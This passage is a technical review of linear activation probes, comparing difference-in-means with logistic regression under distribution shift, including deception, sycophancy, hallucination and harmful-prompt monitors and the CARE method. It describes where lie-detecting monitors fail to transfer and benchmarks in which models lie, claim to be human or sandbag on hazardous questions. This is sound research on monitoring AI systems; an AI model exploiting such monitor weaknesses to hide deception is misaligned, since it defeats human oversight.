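The maximum-margin probe is the shortest w for which yᵢ(w·xᵢ) is at least 1 for every training example. Take the principal directions of the data, along which the activations vary independently of one another in the sense of having zero correlation. Let sₖ² be the variance of the activations along direction k, and let vₖ be the weight on that direction multiplied by sₖ, which measures how much the direction makes the scores vary. Then

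‖w‖² = Σₖ vₖ²/sₖ²

A direction with variance 25 needs only a twenty-fifth as much squared weight as a direction with variance 1 to produce the same spread in the scores. Minimizing ‖w‖² therefore favors high-variance directions, even when a low-variance one separates the classes more cleanly relative to its own spread. An ordinary ridge penalty has the same effect because it also grows with ‖w‖².

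Whitening removes this preference by rotating the data to the principal directions and dividing each one by its standard deviation, so every sₖ becomes 1. It doesn't require labels for the spurious feature or knowledge that one exists. Standardization only rescales the original entries and leaves their correlations in place, so it doesn't fully remove the preference.

Marks and Tegmark point out that the covariance-corrected probe is a difference in means computed after whitening. Holstege and colleagues prove that, for their simulated data with more dimensions than examples and equally large classes, maximum-margin fitting on whitened data gives the same corrected probe, θ multiplied by the pseudo-inverse of the estimated covariance. Every training example then scores exactly +1 or −1, so no example near the boundary has a special influence.

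Their simulation uses 1,000 training examples. The genuine feature is the label plus a little noise. The spurious feature agrees with the label in 90% of cases and is five times as large. They add a varying number of pure noise features and test on data where the spurious feature is unrelated to the label.

Without whitening, logistic regression relied on the spurious feature for most examples and used the noise features to fit the exceptions. The more noise features there were, the easier this became. With whitening, accuracy was nearly perfect when there were fewer noise features than examples, and it stayed far higher than without whitening when there were more. According to the theorem for the case with more noise features than examples, the genuine feature's contribution to the score approaches about 46 times that of the spurious one at these settings.

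A crude probe that uses a plain difference in means would get almost every exception wrong here. The class averages differ four times as much on the spurious feature as on the genuine one, so the weights are (1, 4). The score is typically 1 + 4 × 5 = 21 when the features agree, and 1 − 20 = −19 when they conflict, as they do in the exceptions.

Holstege and colleagues also ran tests on real data, fitting logistic regression probes to the final layer of trained networks. In Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs, the background usually matches the type of bird. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. Worst-group accuracy is the probe's accuracy on the combination of bird and background where it makes the most errors proportionally. Whitening raised it by 13.5 percentage points compared with no preprocessing and by 23.6 points compared with standardization. Whitening also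 helped significantly on CelebA, where hair color is the label and gender is the spurious attribute.

On MultiNLI, whitening made no statistically significant difference to worst-group accuracy, although it did move the probe toward lower-variance features. The task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and words such as "not" are the spurious cue for contradiction. The researchers suggest that negation may not be a high-variance feature and may be needed for the task. The work of language-model monitors is more like this task than like classifying photographs of birds, so the Waterbirds gain is weak evidence about how much whitening would help them.

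Whitening also depends on estimating the covariance. When the simulation had about as many noise features as examples, whitening with the raw estimate performed poorly because it greatly magnified directions that happened to have almost no variance in the sample. Holstege and colleagues therefore use an estimator that adjusts the extreme variances. Their experiments compare ways of preparing data for logistic regression, but don't compare these with a difference in means. They also vary how often the spurious attribute occurs with the label, but not the direction along which a nuisance varies. The tilt example shows that a covariance correction can hurt when that direction changes.

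### Memorized exceptions and early averages

A more flexible model can rely more on a spurious feature even when training gives extra weight to the exceptions. In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) trained models of increasing size while weighting each combination of label and spurious attribute equally.

On Waterbirds, a small model with 90 random features had a worst-group error of 26.6%. Models large enough to fit all the training data had a lower average error but a worst-group error of at least 42.4%. On CelebA, the worst-group error rose from 25.6% for the smallest network to more than 60% for large ones.

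The proposed explanation depends on how many examples a model has to memorize. If 900 of 1,000 training examples match the spurious pattern, a model that uses a precise spurious feature must memorize about 100 exceptions. If the genuine feature alone gets 16% of examples wrong, a model that relies on it must memorize about 160. Memorizing an example requires extra weight on noise features, so the solution with the shortest weight vector w tends to use the spurious feature. A small model can't memorize the exceptions, so if training counts them heavily, the model has to find a pattern that also works for them.

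Sagawa and colleagues prove a version of this for linear classifiers. With enough noise features, the maximum-margin classifier misclassifies at least two thirds of the worst group, while a reweighted classifier without noise features misclassifies less than a quarter. The theorem assumes that at least 99.95% of examples match the spurious pattern and that the spurious feature is much less noisy than the genuine one. The simulations show the same tendency when 90% of examples match. Larger models were no longer worse once the groups were balanced or the spurious feature was noisy enough.

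This is the precise-cue case again, and a covariance correction wouldn't solve it because the correction also favors less noisy features. Without the extra weight on exceptions, models of every size did badly on the worst group, so the results don't show that small models are safe by default.

Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, ask why a classifier would use a spurious feature when the genuine one predicts the label perfectly. They find that this can happen because the full maximum-margin solution uses the spurious feature or because training stops too soon.

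The maximum-margin cause rests on an observation about image data. Separating more examples requires a longer w, probably because larger samples contain harder cases. Separating only the few exceptions therefore takes a much shorter w than separating everything. As a result, using the spurious feature to separate the majority and the genuine features mainly for the exceptions takes less total weight.

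Nagarajan and colleagues give a lower bound on the weight that the spurious feature keeps even when training is taken to the limit. Let r be the length of w needed to fit the exceptions divided by the length needed to fit all the data, using only genuine features in both cases. If the spurious feature takes the values ±1, its weight is at least 1 − 2√r, which is 0.6 for r = 0.04. Flipping the feature then lowers the score in favor of the correct class by at least 1.2, which is enough to misclassify any example that had a margin of 1.

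Stopping too soon can reduce accuracy even in data without that geometry. Suppose that x₁ = y always, while x₂ = 2y for 90% of examples and −2y for the other 10%. The maximum-margin direction is (1, 0), which classifies every example correctly. The class averages are ±(1, 1.6), so the difference in means is proportional to (1, 1.6). This direction gives positive exceptions a score of 1 − 3.2 = −2.2 and misclassifies every exception. Its accuracy is 90% in training and falls to zero if x₂ = −2y for all examples.

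The first step of gradient descent, which follows the difference in means, therefore picks up the spurious feature. Nagarajan and colleagues prove that later steps remove it very slowly, and even more slowly when the spurious correlation is stronger. More optimization is the remedy here, because using the difference in means amounts to stopping after the first step, before later steps have removed any of the spurious feature.

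The researchers isolated this effect in neural networks by duplicating the majority images until they outnumbered the exceptions ten to one. Duplication doesn't move any point, so it leaves the maximum-margin boundary unchanged. Networks trained on the duplicated data nevertheless relied more on the spurious feature.

Rebalancing the data addresses both causes if the developer can label the spurious attribute. Sagawa and colleagues discarded examples from the larger groups of CelebA until all groups were the same size, which left 3.4% of the training set. A large network trained on what remained had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the best small network trained on the full set. Both networks had an average error of about 11%.

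### Small gains in a drifting population

The changes discussed so far are abrupt ones, in which a nuisance changes direction or a correlation reverses. Hand considers gradual drift, and argues that fitting captures the largest patterns first, so the later gains are small and easily lost. On ten randomly selected datasets, linear discriminant analysis achieved between 85% and 100% of the improvement that the best published method made over always guessing the most common class.

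In the British bank data, drift could erase such a gain before anyone benefited from it. The loans ran for two years, so by the time the bank knew which of its first 5,000 customers had repaid, the decision tree's lead had already begun to shrink.

This evidence supports simple rules over flexible ones. It doesn't support the difference in means over logistic regression, because the simple rule tested was linear discriminant analysis, which includes the covariance correction.

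Hand's premise that coarse features persist can also fail. In the spurious-feature example, the feature that flips is x₂, which has the larger difference between class averages. Yoo and Skapars's role-play lie detector put weight on an explicit "No," a coarse feature of the training dialogues that other kinds of lie may lack.

Other statisticians questioned how much the evidence showed. Stine, in *Comment*, agreed with many of the criticisms but had expected more examples of complex models failing. Holte (2006), in *Elaboration on Two Points*, added evidence for simple rules but noted that analysts can compare classifiers even without knowing the future class ratio or the costs of different errors. A change in the class ratio alone doesn't affect AUROC, so it gives no reason to prefer a cruder tool. In *Rejoinder*, Hand accepted that methods for handling drift exist but agreed that designers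 seldom build them into a classification rule.

### Matching the tool to the change

None of these results shows that the difference in means is the safest detector in general. The closest guarantee is for changing activations, not reading them. *diff in means*, a post by the AI research group EleutherAI, proves that adding the difference in means is the best worst-case way to push a model's internal concept in a chosen direction when all we know is that the concept predicts the labels better than a constant guess. The post leaves open whether the same direction is robust for detection. The examples above show that any answer has to specify the kind of change the detector faces.

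A nuisance's average also commonly shifts. If z in the tilt example averages 1 instead of 0 for both classes, every score moves by 0.6 with the crude difference in means but only 0.17 with the corrected direction. The AUROCs stay the same, but the accuracy of a monitor with a fixed threshold falls to 83.8% with the difference in means and 94.8% with the corrected direction.

The table gives accuracies from the worked examples, with the difference in means first and the corrected direction second. These accuracies assume enough data to estimate both directions well. With few examples, estimation error can cancel the correction's advantage.

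| Change from training to new data | Tool it favors | Accuracy on new data |
|---|---|---|
| No change | Corrected | 90.0% vs 95.4% |
| Nuisance grows stronger in the same direction | Corrected | 77.9% vs 93.5% |
| Nuisance's average shifts, threshold stays fixed | Corrected | 83.8% vs 94.8% |
| Nuisance turns to a direction the tilt doesn't cancel | Difference in means | 90.0% vs 80.2% |
| Nuisance disappears | Difference in means, slightly | 97.7% vs 96.1% |
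| Large, noisy spurious feature reverses | Corrected | 35.5% vs 74.9% |
| Small, precise spurious feature reverses | Difference in means | 77.2% vs 2.6% |

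## Transfer tests: averaged and fitted linear probes on unseen datasets

The worked examples show which changes can cause a reversal, but not how often real datasets differ in those ways. Researchers look for reversals with transfer tests, in which they train a probe on one dataset and score it on another. Judging the claim takes four scores, because both tools must be tested on both familiar and new data. Many published comparisons lack at least one of these scores.

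### Simple true and false statements

In the best-known transfer test, Marks and Tegmark trained probes on short statements about one subject, such as which of two numbers is larger, and tested them on other subjects, such as the meanings of Spanish words. They used Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. On the two larger models, every method trained on comparisons phrased both ways ("larger than" and "smaller than") scored above 95% on the Spanish words. Averaged over all test sets, difference in means did about as well as logistic regression on these two models and worse on the 7B model. It also did poorly on the 70B model when trained on statements about cities together with their negations, which Marks and Tegmark could not explain.

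The averaged and fitted probes tied on new data, so the test doesn't show a reversal. It also doesn't show how far the plain difference-in-means probe's score dropped, because Marks and Tegmark scored the covariance-corrected version on the training dataset instead.

*How well do truth probes generalise?* (mishajw, 2024), a blog post, reports a larger test on the chat version of the 13B model. The test used eight fitting methods, 18 datasets and ten layers to produce about 1,400 probes, each trained on 400 questions. It measured "recovered accuracy", a probe's accuracy on a new dataset as a percentage of the accuracy of the best probe trained on that dataset. This measure can make weak probes look better than they are, because if the best probe gets 90% of two-choice questions right, guessing recovers 56%.

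The best probe was a difference in means trained on questions about the topics of encyclopedia entries, and it recovered 92.8% on average. However, it was picked from 1,400 candidates, and other methods did nearly as well with the same data and layer. Most methods also had similar averages.

Linear discriminant analysis, which adds a covariance correction to the difference in means, was the exception. It beat the plain difference in means on its training dataset but transferred much worse than any other method. One of the researchers behind *The Geometry of Truth* commented on the post that they had found the same thing.

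This is a rank reversal, though both probes are versions of the difference in means. With 400 examples and 5,120 activation entries, the covariance estimate must have been poor, but that alone would also have hurt the corrected probe on its training dataset. More likely, the correction fitted nuisances specific to that dataset, as in the tilt example.

### Models trained to err for "Bob"

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) cites Marks and Tegmark as finding that difference in means is more robust to distribution shifts, but Marks and Tegmark reported only a tie. Mallen and colleagues' own experiment supports the claim better, at least for arithmetic.

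"Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models" fine-tunes language models to answer correctly when the prompt contains the name "Alice" and to make systematic errors when it contains "Bob". In the addition dataset, for example, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high. The paper then trains probes on Alice's easiest questions and tests them on Bob's hardest. A probe will pass this test if it tracks what the model knows, but not if it tracks what the model is about to answer.

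The first version of the paper covered only arithmetic and found that difference in means generalized best. The later version has 12 datasets, including tasks about language and general knowledge, and its best method is logistic regression on contrast pairs. A contrast pair is the same question followed by each of the two possible answers, and the probe takes both activations together as input.

The scores in the table are shares of a performance gap. A score of 0 matches the performance of a probe trained to predict Bob's answers, and 1 matches that of a probe trained on correct answers in Alice's contexts. The table omits two datasets where these two probes perform so similarly that the ratio is mostly noise.

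| Task | Logistic regression | Difference in means | Logistic regression, contrast pairs | Difference in means, contrast pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hemisphere of a city | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.78 |
| Science questions | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.26 |
| Sentiment of a review | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| Implication or contradiction | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| Addition | 0.74 | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
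| Subtraction | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.49 | 0.69 |
| Multiplication | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| Modular addition | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Squaring | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Average over all datasets | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.72 |

On ordinary prompts, difference in means leads on all five arithmetic tasks and logistic regression leads on the other four. Contrast pairs change the order only for multiplication. The overall winner changed because the later version added tasks on which logistic regression does better, so the original finding about arithmetic still stands. The averages also differ only slightly, since going from 0.68 to 0.75 raises the AUROC by only about 0.02.

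Mallen and colleagues report that difference in means had a relatively poor AUROC on its training data but matched logistic regression on ordinary prompts. Logistic regression therefore had the larger average drop. Difference in means probably went from behind to ahead on some of the arithmetic tasks, provided that it started behind on those too.

Moving from Alice's easy questions to Bob's hard ones changes both the difficulty and the context, and Mallen and colleagues also tested each change separately. Difference in means generalized better than the other linear classifiers from easy to hard questions, but not from truthful to untruthful contexts. This may help explain the arithmetic results. Harder sums contain larger numbers, so nuisance features related to the size or length of a number would change between training and testing.

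The ranking also depended on details that have little to do with probes. The main experiments used LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training small added matrices. When Mallen and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights instead, the share recovered by difference in means fell from 0.68 to 0.57, and that of logistic regression from 0.68 to 0.63. On one model, Mistral 7B, varying the text of the questions and ending each with the same request for a verdict widened the lead of difference in means from 0.11 to 0.21. Logistic regression had a fixed penalty of 0.001 in all these comparisons, so the results don't show how well it would do with a tuned penalty.

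### Deception and sycophancy on one model

Bajwa and Poesio report all four scores for each comparison. They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and a penalty of 10 on standardized activations. The ranking of their deception probes reversed on a set of only 54 examples, so the reversal could have been due to chance. They also tested the same probes on 742 role-play dialogues in which characters have a reason to lie. They trained their sycophancy probes on replies to professors who state beliefs about subjects such as geography or translation, and tested them on data containing claims about arithmetic.

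| Behavior and tokens scored | Difference in means: familiar → new | Logistic regression: familiar → new |
|---|---|---|
| Deception, last token | 0.948 → 0.669 | 0.996 → 0.554 |
| Deception, all tokens | 1.000 → 0.654 | 1.000 → 0.706 |
| Sycophancy, last token | 0.976 → 0.879 | 0.975 → 0.847 |
| Sycophancy, all tokens | 0.928 → 0.802 | 0.970 → 0.825 |

The first row shows a clear rank reversal, and this time the error ranges don't overlap. But a developer could avoid it by averaging the scores over all tokens, which makes logistic regression the best probe on the role-play dialogues. For sycophancy on the last token, the two methods start with equal scores, and the fitted probe's score falls slightly more. With all tokens, its score again falls slightly more but remains slightly higher than the other probe's.

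None of these deception probes would be a useful monitor for the role-play dialogues. At a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of honest answers, the best one caught about 8% of the lies and the others between 1% and 2%. For each behavior, Bajwa and Poesio chose the layer where difference in means performed best, which slightly favors that cruder method.

They took their penalty and the role-play dialogues from *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, a 2025 paper by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research. That team compared several probes, including both of these, on the larger Llama-3.3-70B. According to Bajwa and Poesio, logistic regression was best at separating deceptive answers from transcripts unrelated to deception, but the methods were about equally good at separating deceptive answers from honest ones.

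The first task is easier in one respect, because a probe can succeed by recognizing the kind of situation in which lies occur. That ability is useful in a monitor that must not flag ordinary conversations, but success on this task is weaker evidence that the probe detects lying.

Apollo's logistic-regression probe scored 0.964 on the role-play dialogues, compared with 0.706 for Bajwa and Poesio's best probe. Bajwa and Poesio suggest that Apollo's larger model explains the difference. This difference is about five times the gap between the two fitting methods on their own model when they scored all tokens.

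### New kinds of lie

Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, tested seven kinds of probe on lies told for different reasons. Their main comparison used Mistral-Small-3.1-24B and 1,000 training samples from DolusChat, a collection of truthful and deceptive chat replies. They trained logistic regression for 20 passes over the data. The test sets come from Liars' Bench, an earlier benchmark:

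- In *Convincing Game*, the model tries to persuade the user of something false about itself, such as that it is human.
- In *Gender Secret*, it denies knowing the user's gender.
- In *Harm-Pressure Choice*, it picks wrong answers to multiple-choice questions on hazardous topics.
- In *Harm-Pressure Knowledge Report*, it denies knowing how to do something dangerous.

The table gives AUROCs for probes at two depths in the network.

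| Test set | Difference in means, 20% depth | Logistic regression, 20% depth | Difference in means, 66% depth | Logistic regression, 66% depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing Game | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.44 | 0.84 |
| Gender Secret | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Harm-Pressure Choice | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Harm-Pressure Knowledge Report | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.13 |

Logistic regression averages 0.47 and difference in means 0.41, but this gap comes entirely from Convincing Game. On the other three sets, logistic regression averages 0.36 and difference in means 0.37. Moustafa and colleagues do not give scores for these probes on held-out DolusChat replies, so we cannot tell which tool lost more. In one case, however, the crude tool, difference in means, transferred far worse, scoring 0.40 lower at the deeper layer.

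The scores of 0.13 to 0.19 in the last row mean that both methods tend to rank the false denials as more honest than the honest replies. Moustafa and colleagues suggest that the probes found a feature whose relationship to lying is reversed in this setting. Flipping the sign of the probes' outputs would raise the scores to between 0.81 and 0.87, but an operator would need labelled examples of the new lies to know to do this. Averaging doesn't help here, because the difference in means depends on the same feature.

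Fitted probes also lost a lot of accuracy on unfamiliar lies in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), which tests lie detectors on three large models. With 3,000 training examples on Llama-3.3-70B, the gap between familiar and unfamiliar lies ranged from 0.18 on Convincing Game to 0.49 on Harm-Pressure Choice. More training data sometimes made transfer worse. Estimation error should shrink with more data, so this points to differences between the kinds of lie.

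### When the averages themselves change

Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, studied probes that detect hallucinations, or false and unsupported statements by a language model. They ran three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on ready-made correct and hallucinated answers from three datasets. On held-out answers from the same dataset, difference-in-means probes averaged 0.834, logistic regression probes with no penalty averaged 0.928, and those with a strong penalty averaged 0.952.

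They conclude that the signal is mostly a shift in the average activation. Part of their evidence is that detection fell to chance, 0.499, after they removed the difference-in-means direction from the activations. But this result is nearly guaranteed, whether or not the difference in means was a good detector. Removing that direction makes the two class averages equal, so every linear score w·x has the same average in both classes.

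The in-distribution gap of 0.118 is more informative because it measures how much the difference in means misses. Adding a covariance correction with a stabilized estimate of Σ raised the score to 0.920, closing 73% of the gap. Most of what the difference in means lacks on familiar data is therefore information about correlated noise.

Lee and colleagues also compared the difference-in-means directions from different datasets and found an average cosine similarity of only about 0.12. When they split one dataset, TruthfulQA, by question category, the similarity between the two halves' directions was 0.85. The directions were thus stable within a dataset but differed between datasets.

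In a small pilot, a difference-in-means direction fitted to ready-made answers scored 0.477 on answers that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct generated itself, which is no better than guessing. Logistic regression also transferred poorly. Even after adapting to 500 labelled examples from a new dataset, it averaged 0.703 on Mistral-7B, compared with 0.931 for probes trained in the usual way on that dataset. The two tests differ too much to show which tool is more brittle, but the pilot does show that a difference in means can fall to chance when the source of the text changes.

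The makeup of the training set can also shift the averages. This matters for rare behavior, where a developer may have thousands of harmless examples and only a few harmful ones. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, simulated this with spam detection on Gemma-2-9b, training probes on emails and testing them on emails and text messages. With 1 to 10 spam examples, using 1,750 ordinary emails instead of a balanced set raised AUROC on emails by 0.045, averaged over the five best probes. On text messages, AUROC rose by only 0.012, and the share of spam caught at a 1% false-alarm rate fell by 3.1 percentage points.

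One of their probes compares an activation's cosine similarity to the average spam email with its similarity to the average ordinary email. It is similar to difference in means, which they did not test directly. When they added many AI-written spam emails to the training set, this probe got much worse on real emails, while logistic regression improved moderately. They suggest that the synthetic emails were too alike and pulled the average toward their style. An average counts every near-copy equally, whereas logistic regression gives little weight to examples it already classifies confidently.

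### How the penalty can create a reversal

Every one of these tests compares the difference in means with logistic regression at a particular penalty, and the reported penalties are hard to compare. The widely used software library scikit-learn asks for a number C, which multiplies the total prediction error. In terms of the λ in the formula for logistic regression,

λ = 1/(nC)

With 500 examples, the default C = 1 gives a light penalty of λ = 0.002, and C = 0.001 gives λ = 2. If a researcher adds data without changing C, λ shrinks.

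Tyagi and Heimersheim used C = 1 in their main results to simulate having too few positive examples for tuning. Lee and colleagues tested instruction-tuned models on familiar data, where logistic regression at the best layer averaged 0.935 with C = 1 and 0.957 with C = 0.001. A poor default C can therefore make fitting look worse than it has to.

Tuning a probe can improve its scores on data like its training set and still harm transfer. *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (2026) includes a test on six language models in which probes are trained on JailbreakBench prompts and scored on XSTest prompts. As cross-validation on JailbreakBench chose weaker penalties, logistic regression's score on XSTest dropped on all six models, while the difference-in-means probe's score stayed flat. The invented table of penalties has the same pattern.

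More training data alone can also fit a probe more closely to its source, so the penalty is not the only possible cause. *Train Once, Transfer Where?* reports another experiment that held the shrinkage in a covariance-corrected probe fixed while the training set grew. Scores rose on the original language model but fell when the probe was moved to a different one.

The same question arises for the medical probes in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*. The crude probe outperformed the fitted one on clinical notes for all four language models, and the researchers think the regularized fit probably gave too much weight to the textbook style of the training data. Repeating the comparison at several regularization strengths would help check this. If stronger regularization removes the crude probe's lead, the problem was how the researchers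 tuned logistic regression, and a developer could keep the fitted probe.

### What differs between two datasets

Even with a well-chosen penalty, a transfer test changes many things at once. Bajwa and Poesio trained their deception probes on true statements worded identically in the honest and deceptive versions, where only the instructions to the model differed. The test set of 54 examples has the same structure, and four of their five probes scored above 0.95 on it. In the role-play dialogues, the honest and deceptive answers use different words, and no probe scored above 0.706.

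Bajwa and Poesio think this structural difference may explain the gap. That is a reasonable guess, but the test sets also differ in their scenarios and in how the answers were written, either of which could also affect which fitting method performs better.

Published probes also differ in their training data, because each team used its own. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) evaluates eight earlier probes on one new dataset and cautions that the results mainly compare training data. All eight are linear, and several use logistic regression, so a gap between two of them may not be due to the fitting method at all.

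Averaging over many held-out datasets makes the result depend less on any one pair, but the collection can have its own flaws. Only 7 of the 29 datasets in *Latent Undertow* contain both positive and negative examples. AUROC needs both, so researchers who score each held-out dataset separately can compute it for only those seven. The other 22 also create a shortcut during training, because a probe can predict the label of every example in them by identifying which dataset the example came from. This doesn't help on a dataset the probe has never seen.

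## Experiments that change one condition at a time

A transfer test changes many things at once, so if the difference in means does better, researchers can't tell which change it handled better or whether it would do better again on a third dataset. They can test one change at a time by keeping the same kinds of example and changing only how often two features occur together, or by keeping the content and changing only the wording. The theory makes a different prediction for each kind of change, so these experiments also test it.

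### When the context predicts the label

Karlekar and colleagues trained probes on data where an irrelevant context strongly predicts the label. In their simplest task, a probe must tell whether the subject of an unfinished sentence is singular or plural. The context is the sentence's structure, which is either simple ("The grandfather") or contains a relative clause ("The grandfather that the father visits"). In the training data, 95% of singular subjects appear in simple sentences and 95% of plural subjects appear with a relative clause. The tests keep, remove or reverse this link without changing the balance of singular and plural subjects.

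A probe that ignored number and used only the structure would get about 95%, 50% and 5% right on the three tests. The table shows the actual accuracies, including some for a second task, recognizing harmful prompts. In that task, the context is whether the prompt is direct or disguised, for instance as role-play.

| Task, model and layer | Probe | Link as in training | No link | Link reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
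| Number, GPT-2 layer 10 | Difference in means | 93.3% | 50.0% | 6.0% |
| | Logistic regression | 93.2% | 56.6% | 19.2% |
| Number, GPT-2 layer 11 | Difference in means | 93.3% | 50.0% | 6.0% |
| | Logistic regression | 94.4% | 63.2% | 31.3% |
| Number, Ministral-3B layer 10 | Difference in means | 93.3% | 50.0% | 6.0% |
| | Logistic regression | 92.9% | 50.5% | 7.2% |
| Harmful prompts, Gemma-2B layer 10 | Difference in means | 94.7% | 69.3% | 44.0% |
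| | Logistic regression | 94.5% | 70.8% | 46.5% |

On the grammar task, the difference in means behaves almost exactly like a probe that uses only the structure. Relative clauses make up 95% of the plural examples and 5% of the singular ones, so the difference in means contains the vector that separates plural from singular plus 0.9 times the vector that separates the two structures. Structure probably changes the activation much more than number does, because the probes read the last token, which is "grandfather" in one structure and "visits" in the other. Structure therefore plays the role of the large spurious feature that skewed the difference in means in the theoretical example.

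Logistic regression also relied on the structure, but usually less. Karlekar and colleagues tested ten combinations of task, model and layer, and logistic regression did better than the difference in means on the most severe shift in each. It was still not a usable probe, since an accuracy of 19.2% is far worse than guessing. But the difference in means, the cruder tool, was at least as brittle as logistic regression throughout.

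On one task, recognizing toxic statements about demographic groups, the cruder probe (the difference in means) lost more than the other probe when the mixture of groups changed, which is the opposite of the usual claim. In the training data, 65% of the statements were about LGBTQ people. On GPT-2 layer 9, the difference in means scored 70.8% against the other probe's 65.6% when the test statements had the same mixture, but 59.2% against 62.7% when all eight groups were equally common. The test sets had only 120 statements, so the second gap is about four statements. In the other two settings for this task, the two probes started level and the difference in means again lost more.

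The logistic regression in these tests was not fitted as closely as possible to its training data. Training stopped early, based on accuracy on validation data with the same 95% link, and some of the probes also had penalties on their weights. A probe that read number correctly would have scored 100% on that validation data. Logistic regression scored only about 93% on matching test data, so it had not learned everything it could from the training source. Gradient descent starts along the difference in means and removes a spurious feature slowly, so the remaining dependence on structure may come from too little fitting.

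### A shared direction plus a remainder

Karlekar and colleagues' own method is called Context-Aided Representation Extraction (CARE). It fits one direction for all contexts and an additional direction for each context. The score of an activation x from context z is

w₀·x + w_z·x + b

Here w₀ is the shared direction, and w_z is the remainder for that context. Both have length 1, and w_z is at right angles to w₀, so it can't duplicate what the shared direction measures. Training fits the shared direction and all the remainders together. An optional penalty discourages a shared direction that works much better in some contexts than in others. An operator can use the whole formula if they know the context of a new example, or drop the remainder if they don't.

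On GPT-2 layer 10, the shared direction alone scored 99.4%, 90.9% and 84.5% on the three grammar tests. It was also the better probe on familiar data, which supports the suspicion that logistic regression had stopped before reaching the best solution. On Ministral-3B, the shared direction scored 79.4% on the reversed test, but adding the remainder reduced this to 6.1%, about the score of a probe that reads only the structure. The remainder had apparently captured the structure, so the shared direction could measure grammatical number.

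The context labels may matter less than the design suggests. Three other methods used the same labels to search for a single direction that works equally well in every context, and they scored between 13.2% and 22.3% on the reversed GPT-2 test, much like ordinary logistic regression. Karlekar and colleagues also retrained CARE after flipping half of the context labels at random, which makes the labels uninformative. The shared direction still scored 88.0% on GPT-2 (83.5% with correct labels) and 75.0% on Ministral-3B (77.6% with correct labels). They take this as evidence that the shared direction is stable. The result also suggests that much of CARE's advantage comes from fitting a second direction, or from fixing the lengths, rather than from knowing the contexts.

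CARE also transferred to a separate dataset, WildGuard, in a test on 400 prompts, half of them harmful and half of them disguised. On Gemma-2B, CARE's shared direction got 79.7% right, compared with 66.5% for the best baseline, 65.7% for logistic regression and 65.2% for the difference in means. Adding the remainder lowered CARE's accuracy to 64.7%, although it helped slightly with steering. On Qwen2.5-7B, the shared direction beat the best baseline by only 3.0 points at one layer and 3.5 at another, so the Gemma result is the most favorable of the three.

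### The same medical questions in four styles

In the CARE experiments, the context predicts the label during training. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* examines changes in writing style, which never predicted the label. The researchers had the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrite each of 500 questions from a US medical licensing exam as textbook prose, a patient's question, a clinical note and a casual internet post. A textbook question about the most frequent "etiology of right-sided heart failure" becomes "Most common etiology R-sided HF?" as a clinical note.

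In every style, each question appears once with the correct answer and once with a wrong one, so style alone doesn't predict the label. The probes were trained on 400 textbook-style questions, using four language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. The table gives AUROCs averaged over the four models.

| Style | Logistic regression | Difference in means |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook (as in training) | 0.776 | 0.754 |
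| Patient | 0.737 | 0.723 |
| Casual post | 0.699 | 0.690 |
| Clinical note | 0.673 | 0.731 |

The ranking of the two probes reverses only on clinical notes. Logistic regression leads the difference in means by about 0.02 on textbook prose and by 0.01 on patients' questions and casual posts, but trails it by about 0.06 on clinical notes. The scores for the three new styles include rewritten versions of questions from the training set. On clinical notes about questions that neither probe had seen, the difference in means has a larger lead of 0.070.

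The contrast with CARE's tests fits the theory. In those tests, sentence structure was a large spurious feature. The style of the medical data is constant during training, so neither probe can use it as a cue. Logistic regression can still tilt to cancel whatever else varies in textbook prose, and the tilt may make the probe worse on shorthand if shorthand has different nuisances, as in the worked example where the nuisance changed direction. No one has measured the tilt of these medical probes, so this explanation remains a hypothesis.

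The researchers' own explanation, the regularization penalty, is hard to reconcile with the mathematics, because a stronger penalty moves logistic regression toward the difference in means. Their setting of C = 1 with 800 training examples corresponds to a light penalty (λ = 0.00125), so if the penalty is to blame, it was probably too weak.

Changing the training data helped about as much as changing the recipe. Logistic regression trained on an equal mix of the four styles, with no more questions in total, gained an average of 0.079 on clinical notes and lost at most 0.033 on textbook prose. The choice of layer mattered about as much. Logistic regression lost an average of 0.095 on the three new styles with the best layer for each style, and 0.160 with the layer chosen on textbook data alone, as a developer without other data would have to do.

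The same study separated the effect of style from those of specialty and corpus. These are the average losses for logistic regression:

| Change | Loss in AUROC |
|---|---|
| Medical specialties absent from training | 0.031 |
| New writing style, same exam | 0.095 |
| Medical questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test | 0.12 |
| MedMCQA, from Indian medical entrance exams | 0.21 |

Style and specialty together don't explain the loss on MedMCQA. Its questions are also much shorter than the US exam's, so the researchers had Claude expand 100 of them into descriptions of a patient, leaving the answers unchanged. The AUROC hardly moved (0.559, compared with 0.561 for the original dataset). When Claude rewrote the answers as well, it rose to 0.727. The researchers conclude by elimination that the problem lies in how the exam's writers constructed the wrong answers. But the rewritten answers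 also shared the training data's phrasing, so this last comparison doesn't isolate a single cause.

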